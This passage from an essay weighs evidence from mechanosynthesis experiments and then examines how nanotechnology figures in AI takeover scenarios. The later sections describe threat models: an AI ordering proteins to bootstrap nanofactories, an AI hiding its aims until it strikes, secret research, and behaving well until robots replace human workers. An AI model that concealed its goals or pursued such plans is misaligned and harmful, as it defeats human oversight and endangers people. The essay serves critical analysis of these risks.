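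Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tried this on bare silicon. The tool delivered its carbon only about half the time, and in many of the other trials it tore out a silicon atom. When they replaced the germanium with carbon, which holds the pair more tightly, the new tool removed a silicon atom every time. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, kept the germanium but covered the silicon with hydrogen and exposed just two silicon atoms where they wanted the carbon to go.

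| Paper | Operation | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Barrera and colleagues | Remove one hydrogen atom from silicon | 27 of 28 (96%) |
| Blue and colleagues | Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 (54%) |
| Blue and colleagues | Remove a silicon atom with the modified tool | 163 of 163 (100%) |
| Cowie and colleagues | Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | 184 of 197 (93%) |
| Cowie and colleagues | Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 (97%) |
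| Cowie and colleagues | Extend one pair into a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 (92%) |
| Cowie and colleagues | Extend the other pair in the same way | 27 of 32 (84%) |

These results support Smalley's point that pushing molecules together does not guarantee the wanted reaction, but they contradict his claim that nothing could be done about it. The reactions did not need the extra "fingers" that he thought would be required to control the surrounding atoms. Stickiness was a problem on bare silicon, but the chemists could control it by changing one atom in the tool or by preparing the site.

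There is good but indirect evidence that the structures are what the company thinks they are. The researchers inferred them by comparing microscope images with simulations, and such images can mislead. Alonso Perez and colleagues recount that several groups, including their own, saw sharp, bond-like lines between molecules, and that similar lines then appeared where there was no bond. Cowie and colleagues also had other evidence, such as that the tool itself looks different in images after it has lost its carbon. The company treats the underlying data as its intellectual property, though Blue and colleagues invite academic requests for it.

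A fabricator would need to be far more reliable. Multiplying the four success rates that Cowie and colleagues report gives about a 70% chance of completing their eight-carbon pattern without a mistake. The largest pattern in their paper, an X made of nine pairs, has 18 carbon atoms. One of Phoenix's blocks has about 1.4 billion atoms, or 700 million pairs. To have an even chance of building a block without an error, a fabricator could fail only about once in a billion placements. The best of the carbon steps failed twice in 73.

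Repairs could relax that requirement. Blue and colleagues found a stray silicon atom on the workpiece and picked it off with another tool. They could do this because they took an image after each step, but Phoenix's fabricators would do almost no sensing.

These experiments also fall short of a fabricator in other ways. Each tool molecule delivers one pair of carbon atoms before the operator has to move to a fresh one. The carbon forms pairs and short chains on silicon, not a diamond lattice. Cowie and colleagues worked at 4 kelvin, where heat causes only about a ninth as much wobble as at room temperature, so their results do little to answer Jones. The modified tool worked perfectly at 77 kelvin, but only for removing silicon.

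### How fast can a microscope build?

Cowie and colleagues give no building speed, but a different experiment at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee gives some idea of how slow this kind of work is. In *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States*, Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues (2025) trained an AI system to choose the voltage, current and speed for pushing carbon monoxide molecules across a copper surface. The system arranged 37 molecules into a triangular pattern, which made the electrons in the copper behave somewhat like those in graphene.

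This took about 900 attempts over 25 hours, according to the US Department of Energy release that AZoNano reprinted as *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026). A person had to step in when the tip needed reconditioning, according to both the release and the paper, so the release's opening claim that the system worked "without a human operator" is misleading. The work was not mechanosynthesis, because the molecules slid between positions on the copper without being covalently bonded to one another.

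The system placed about 1.5 molecules an hour. Each of Phoenix's fabricators would have to place about 130,000 atoms a second, roughly 300 million times the rate. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the Oak Ridge team was not trying to build quickly and took a new image after every move. Other microscopes have also done much longer automated jobs. Alonso Perez and colleagues mention an atomic memory, built about a decade ago, that took many thousands of steps.

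Phoenix's arms would be fast because they would be tiny, so the slowness of today's microscopes doesn't count against his design. But that slowness is a strong argument against using a microscope to build the first fabricator an atom at a time. At one carbon pair a minute, a microscope would need about 950 years to place a billion atoms, even if it never made a mistake. This route would require many probes working in parallel, much faster probes, or a far simpler first machine.

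Drexler has long preferred to start with molecules, and he points out in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that atomically precise building does not require picking up individual atoms. At a US Department of Energy workshop, Drexler (2015) sketched machines that would assemble themselves from large molecules in solution, then add ready-made molecular blocks to a product under outside control. A gram might contain 10¹⁵ of these machines, and he suggested, with a question mark, that they could make their own weight in products every day.

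This route avoids the slow microscope because chemistry would make the first machines in bulk. But large biological molecules are much softer than diamond, so the problem Jones raised about heat is worse for them. The Nanofactory Collaboration also objected that systems made from DNA or other biopolymers could not build anything nearly as strong or stiff as diamondoid, and wanted to go straight to diamond. Drexler's plan, like his 1981 proposal, would need later generations of machines to reach stiffer materials. Neither approach has yet produced a programmable fabricator.

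## What does nanotechnology do in arguments about AI takeover?

Nobody has built a programmable fabricator, but some writers on AI risk think a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) could build one quickly and in secret. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best known of them, and most critics of the idea are responding to his arguments.

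### How the scenario changed

Yudkowsky (2008) described the scenario in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's book. An AI uses its ability to predict how proteins fold to design a set of proteins, which it orders from commercial laboratories. Someone who doesn't know their purpose mixes them. The proteins form a crude machine that takes instructions, as a ribosome does, and this machine builds a better one. After several stages, the AI has molecular manufacturing. Yudkowsky guessed that the process might take about a week. For an AI thinking a million times faster than a person, that would be about 19,000 years of thought.

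The AI would aim for what Yudkowsky called "rapid infrastructure", a way to change the physical world on a large scale without waiting for people. Molecular machines would suit this because very small machines work fast and atoms are a ready supply of identical parts. He stressed that this was only a route he could think of, and that a smarter mind might find a better one.

He also had an engineering reason for imagining such power. He argued that if an AI would hurt people once it had unlimited power, its design is wrong whether or not it ever gets that power. This use of the scenario requires very little evidence about chemistry, because a cautious engineer plans for conditions that may never occur.

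Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) repeated Yudkowsky's scenario and added a longer one, in which an AI hides its aims while it prepares and then strikes openly. In one version, the AI secretly spreads nanofactories around the world, and they all start making weapons at a set time. These nanofactories would be tiny self-replicators that multiply from a very small stock, unlike Phoenix's table-sized machine. Bostrom also considered an AI that gained power through politics, financial markets or existing weapons, but thought these routes might be slower.

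Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons he expects artificial general intelligence to kill everyone, keeps the opening of the 2008 scenario and adds an ending. The protein machines build "diamondoid bacteria" that run on sunlight, copy themselves using elements from the air, spread around the world and kill everybody at once. The phrase was new, and titotal traced it to a September 2021 Twitter post by Yudkowsky.

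Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave nanotechnology a smaller part in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the book's main story, the AI gains the upper hand through an engineered disease and people's growing dependence on its help. Molecular machines arrive later. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, part of the book's online supplement, describes the technologies in that later part of the story as speculative best guesses.

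Another page of the supplement, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, bases the case on living things instead of diamond. Algae are solar-powered factories about a micron wide. They build themselves with ribosomes and can double their numbers in less than a day. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as proof that such machines are possible, and argue that a good designer could improve on algae.

### Four uses in one essay

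Nanotechnology does four different jobs in *AGI Ruin*, and only one of them depends on whether an AI could really build it.

Item 2 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" claims that a sufficiently intelligent system with some way of influencing the world could make itself independent of human industry and overpower everyone. Yudkowsky uses nanotechnology as a lower bound on what such a system could do, because he thinks existing analysis shows that the machines are physically attainable. This is a much stronger claim than he needed in 2008, when he could treat nanotechnology as a danger that nobody had ruled out, which is enough for an engineer to plan for it. A lower bound has to be something the AI could actually achieve.

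An AI's builders can learn from the failures of weak systems, but in item 3 Yudkowsky thinks they would get only one try with an AI that could build a "nanosystem", because a mistake at that point would be fatal. Here nanotechnology marks a level of ability. An AI would also reach that level if it could build something smarter than itself on hacked computers, or manipulate people as though they were machinery.

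In item 6 he uses nanotechnology to estimate how much power a pivotal act requires, meaning a single large action by an AI's operators that stops anyone else from building a dangerous AI. His example is to have nanomachines hunt down and "burn all GPUs", the chips companies use to train AI. He doesn't advocate this, and calls it a mild overestimate of the power required. The example serves as a test for safety proposals, because he thinks an AI far too weak to burn all GPUs could not stop a reckless competitor, while one that could would be dangerous unless its builders had made it safe.

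Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, rejected the idea of a pivotal act in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thought well-behaved AI systems could gradually lower the risk by helping with safety research, showing people the danger, and using up opportunities that a hostile AI would otherwise exploit. If he is right, no single action has to be as powerful as burning all the GPUs.

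Item 11 concerns training. An AI can learn Go by losing a great many games, but a million failed attempts at nanotechnology would be too expensive. To succeed, an AI would have to apply what it had learned on cheaper, safer tasks, and Yudkowsky worries that its skill might carry over without its good behaviour. The same argument applies to any huge task with few chances to practise. But expensive failures are also a problem for the AI in item 2, which has to get nanotechnology working before anybody notices.

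### When the AI gives the instructions

Phoenix and Drexler's safety argument offers little help against any of this, because it was about accidents. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI gives the instructions and intends to do harm. The locked factories that Phoenix and Treder proposed would not stop the AI either, because it would build its own equipment from scratch.

However, Phoenix and Drexler considered replicators like those in *AGI Ruin* possible but difficult and inefficient. They expected weapons that do not replicate to be easier to make, and an AI with a working nanofactory could make those instead. So the scenario includes a hard engineering project that a takeover might not need.

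Phoenix and Drexler thought people would have little incentive to make replicators that live on air and sunlight, but an AI that could not count on human help would have one. Such replicators need no building, power line or delivery lorry, whereas Phoenix's factories would need so much power and cooling that a big group of them would be hard to hide.

Sunlight would make the replicators slow, though. A solid diamond cube one micron wide weighs about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms. At Phoenix's figure of 5 × 10⁸ joules per kilogram, making another would take about 1.75 × 10⁻⁶ joules. If average sunlight is 250 watts per square metre and the cube uses a tenth of what falls on one face, the time to collect that energy is:

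1.75 × 10⁻⁶ J ÷ (10⁻¹² m² × 250 W/m² × 0.1) = 70,000 seconds, or about 19 hours.

Phoenix's energy figure is on the high side, so the actual doubling time might be several times shorter. Even so, these machines would double about as fast as algae, and hundreds of times more slowly than the replicators Kurzweil imagined.

### Could an AI do it quickly and secretly?

In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal argued that experiments would limit how fast an AI could develop nanotechnology. An AI can play a hundred thousand games of Go in a minute, but a good simulation in quantum chemistry can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. Laboratory workers have to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last attempt failed, so an AI that relied on them would have to work at human speed. It could try to replace them with an automated laboratory, but people would have to build that first,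 and titotal expected this to take more than a few years. People would therefore have "a very good chance" of detecting the project and stopping it. *Contra EY*, another reply to Yudkowsky, similarly argues that the AI depends on people to carry out its research until it has its machines.

Titotal also guessed that Drexler-style nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the 2023 rate of research. Most of the analysis assumed no sudden growth in AI ability, so the guess is not evidence against Yudkowsky's scenario, which starts from a superintelligence. The guess also predates the Ottawa experiments, though those took specialists years of laboratory work.

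Could an AI avoid most of the experiments by calculating the answers? Physicists know the equations that govern chemical reactions, but the cost of solving them exactly grows exponentially with the number of electrons. Chemists therefore use approximations. The cost of density functional theory, the method Freitas and Merkle used, grows roughly as the cube of the system's size. The cost of a standard and more accurate method, called coupled cluster, grows as the seventh power:

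cost of density functional theory ∝ *N*³  
cost of coupled cluster ∝ *N*⁷

Simulating a system ten times larger takes a thousand times as much computation with the faster method and ten million times as much with the more accurate one. The faster method can get a reaction's energy wrong by enough to predict the wrong product. For an unfamiliar reaction, chemists usually need experiments to find out which approximations they can trust.

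This is a good argument against the idea that an AI could design a whole nanofactory by thought alone and get it right the first time. It is weaker if the AI can run some experiments. The difficult chemistry involves only the atoms near the reaction, so nobody has to simulate an entire machine with the computationally demanding method. Chemists also have shortcuts that ignore most interactions between distant electrons, and these have achieved nearly the same accuracy for systems of hundreds of atoms.

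Yudkowsky's favourite precedent is protein folding. In *AGI Ruin*, he recalls critics asking how even a superintelligence could solve it without planet-sized computers. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 used ordinary computing hardware to predict the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as experiments could measure them. This showed that the critics were wrong to assume there was no practical way to get an answer just because calculating it exactly would take an impossible amount of computing power.

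But AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over decades. Nobody has a comparable collection for diamondoid mechanosynthesis. Cowie and colleagues reported only a few hundred successful placements of carbon, all on silicon. An AI could probably learn more from the same data than people can, but it would still need people or machines to produce much more of it.

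More recent results leave the same gap. In *Computational design of serine hydrolases* (2025), Lauko, Pellock and colleagues used AI tools to design working enzymes from scratch, which chemists had long found very difficult. They still had to make and test many designs, and their enzymes cut fairly ordinary bonds in water. The AI system at Oak Ridge also needed hundreds of attempts to arrange its molecules. Progress in mathematics has been much faster. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. A superintelligence therefore seems unlikely to fail for lack of ideas. But someone has to try a new reaction to find out whether it works, whereas a computer can check a formal proof quickly.

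Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI would have to run physical tests, but they don't expect this to delay it much. They think it would be at least 10,000 times faster than a person, so a week's wait would give it time for about 190 years of human thinking. Their supplement's page *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* suggests that it could use that time to combine many experiments in one order, build devices that respond faster than human assistants, or prepare for its ten best guesses at once instead of testing them in turn. These are sensible ways to save time when the AI already knows roughly what might go wrong, but they are less useful against the problems that held up the Nottingham group, such as a microscope tip that keeps changing shape.

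The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave titotal the most direct answer, in the comments on the 2023 post. He wrote that the right test is whether a million superintelligences could do it within a few years. He put the chance that a diamondoid nanofactory is possible at perhaps 80%, and titotal put it at 10% or less. If other materials are allowed, both gave odds of about 95% that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria is possible. Kokotajlo "wildly" guessed a 50% chance of seeing a very powerful machine of this general kind, but only about 5% that it would be made of diamondoid. He admitted that he had more or less made the numbers up, and thought titotal had too.

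Kokotajlo imagined superintelligences with "an obedient human nation of servants", not a secret project. Titotal asked whether all of those people would keep quiet, and why AIs that could control people so completely would need nanotechnology. This is a serious difficulty, because an AI with more help could more believably develop nanotechnology in a few years, but an AI with a whole country at its disposal has already gone a long way towards taking over. Kokotajlo later wrote that he had not assumed nanotechnology would come before a takeover, in which case nanotechnology would not explain how the takeover happened.

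### Does the machine have to be stronger than biology?

Titotal had also complained about the word "diamondoid", which most chemists use for a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons. Yudkowsky replied in November 2023 that he had mostly switched to saying "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people panic about the lack of known ways to build a diamond lattice. Titotal answered that the new term was worse, since every existing bacterium is full of covalent bonds.

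Yudkowsky points out that covalent bonds join the atoms along a protein chain, but much weaker forces fold the chain into shape. He thinks an engineer could use strong bonds throughout to make tiny machines that would easily tear living cells apart. In his view, evolution didn't do this because it proceeds by small changes that each have to be useful, and a protein held in shape by weak forces is easier to modify in small steps.

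Titotal criticised this in a second post, *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents of biology*, and Yudkowsky defended it in the comments. The blogger bhauth then answered Yudkowsky in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*. Bhauth first objected that strong bonds do not guarantee a strong material, because most materials fail at cracks and flaws. Diamond films six millimetres wide have broken at 230 to 410 megapascals, and bhauth considers carbon fibre both stronger and more reliable. Spider silk can be stronger than steel, so evolution has done better than Yudkowsky suggests. These corrections are fair, but they matter less for a machine a micron wide, which is too small to contain many flaws.

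The second objection is stronger. Yudkowsky had seen little reason to think that making diamond with enzymes would be physically difficult. Bhauth replied that growing diamond involves very reactive intermediates that enzymes cannot stabilise. When an enzyme joins two carbon atoms, it relies on nearby chemical groups to control the half-finished reaction. A carbon atom in a diamond surface may already have three bonds to other carbons, which leaves very little room for such groups. After bhauth explained this, one commenter who had thought that enzymes might add the carbon step by step agreed that it would be very hard.

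The Ottawa experiments fit bhauth's account quite well, since the chemists placed their carbon in a vacuum at 4 kelvin, surrounded by large equipment. A protein machine floating in water has none of these conditions. The scenario needs either an intermediate stage whose chemistry nobody has worked out or a final machine made of something other than diamond.

*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* takes the second option. It argues that, with so many possible designs, at least one would probably have much the same practical effect as Drexler's machines. This is a reasonable claim about physics, but an AI would still have to find such a design, and a larger space of designs can take longer to search.

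Yudkowsky and Soares make their case safer by starting from algae, which undeniably exist. But algae are a weak lower bound, because people live alongside them without much trouble. To argue that a machine could kill everyone, Yudkowsky and Soares also need to show that a superintelligence could greatly improve on biology within a short time, and the existence of algae does not show that.

### Does a takeover need nanotechnology?

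A common reply to the arguments about chemistry is that an AI takeover need not depend on nanotechnology. In the discussion *For FAI*, one commenter reads nanotechnology as one of a dozen powerful technologies that an AI might invent or use in a new way, and concludes that at least one of them would probably work. If each of twelve methods had an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.8¹² = 93%. But the methods are not independent. If all of them require the AI to do years of research in secret, and there is a 50% chance that it could, then the chance that at least one succeeds cannot exceed 50%, however many methods there are.

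The reply is still right that an AI could do enormous harm without a nanofactory. It might use an engineered disease, hacked weapons, or robots that people already relied on. Christiano similarly expected in 2022 that by the time any AI could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, other AI systems would either have killed people in more boring ways or have transformed human research and development. The mathematical results of 2026 fit the second possibility, since AI has changed mathematical research and nobody has a nanofactory. If AI also speeds up research on defences, an AI with a secret laboratory would face much better-equipped opponents than in Yudkowsky's scenario.

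Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubted in 2008 that manufacturing would suddenly become local. He made the case in *Whither Manufacturing?*, which he and Yudkowsky reprinted in their collected debate about AI. He thought that people who imagine a household appliance that can make anything generalise too much from the personal computer, and he saw no general law that production becomes more local. Large plants are often cheaper, and factories depend on suppliers and on skilled workers whose knowledge is hard to automate. An AI trying to escape human control might pay more for a factory of its own, so cost alone would not stop it. Dependence on suppliers is a harder problem, because a single project would have to replace many specialised industries at once.

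Nanotechnology would matter most for the timing of a takeover. As commenters on bhauth's post pointed out, an AI that killed everyone today would soon lose its electricity and supply of chips. It would have a reason to behave well until robots could run the power stations, mines and chip factories without people. Building enough robots would probably take years, and everybody would see them. An AI with self-copying molecular factories might not need to wait, and could attack people with little warning.

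Preparing for one of these dangers may therefore do little about the other. Closer checks on orders for synthetic DNA might obstruct Yudkowsky's AI, but they wouldn't stop a society from gradually handing its factories and armies over to machines. Drexler, who has more reason than most to think nanotechnology important, suggests in his essay on AI and nanotechnology that nanotechnology's prospects may matter less than they seem.
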